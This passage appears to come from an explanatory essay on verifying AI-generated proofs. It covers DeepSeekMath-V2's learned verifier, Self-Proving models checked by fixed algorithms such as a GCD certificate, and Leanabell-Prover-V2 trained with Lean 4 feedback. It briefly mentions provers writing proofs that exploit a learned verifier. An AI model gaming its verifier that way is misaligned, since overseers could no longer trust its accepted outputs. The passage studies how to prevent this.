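*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a verifier on whole proofs. Mathematical experts first scored a random sample of proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal error or gap. Reinforcement learning then trained the verifier to list a proof's problems and score it on the same scale.

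Kirchner and colleagues, and Kim and Lee, used labels that depend only on the final answer, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out counts as correct. Expert scores avoid this problem, but experts can score only a limited number of proofs, and a proof written to exploit the verifier may look nothing like the ones they scored.

### Verifiers that don't learn

Writing the verifier by hand avoids the problem of training a leader. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train what they call a Self-Proving model, which gives an answer and then proves it to a fixed verification algorithm. Only the prover learns, either by imitating successful proofs or through rewards when the algorithm accepts.

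Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that it was right. A simple calculation can check such an answer. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6, for example, it's enough to show that 6 divides both numbers and that

6 = 3 × 30 − 2 × 42

Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides the right-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. No prover can produce such an equation for a common divisor that isn't the greatest, so the soundness error is exactly 0.

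With a fixed verifier, the designer proves soundness once, for every input and every prover, as Paradise's lecture sets out. Training affects only how often, on average over inputs, the model gives a correct answer and proves it. If the model fails on a rare input, the verifier rejects and the user gets no answer rather than a wrong one.

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) uses the same division of labour for formal mathematics. Its 7-billion-parameter prover learns from the feedback of Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. For two starting models, training increased the share of test problems solved at least once in 128 attempts by 3.2% and 2.0%. One success in 128 attempts is useful because Lean identifies the proof that works. If a verifier sometimes accepts false proofs, more attempts also make it more likely that it will accept one.

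This works only if someone already knows how to check the claim. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. No checker like Lean can fully check a program whose specification is partly in ordinary language. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore expect interactive proofs to scale best to real systems if the verifier can learn the protocol, even though a learned verifier has no proof of soundness.
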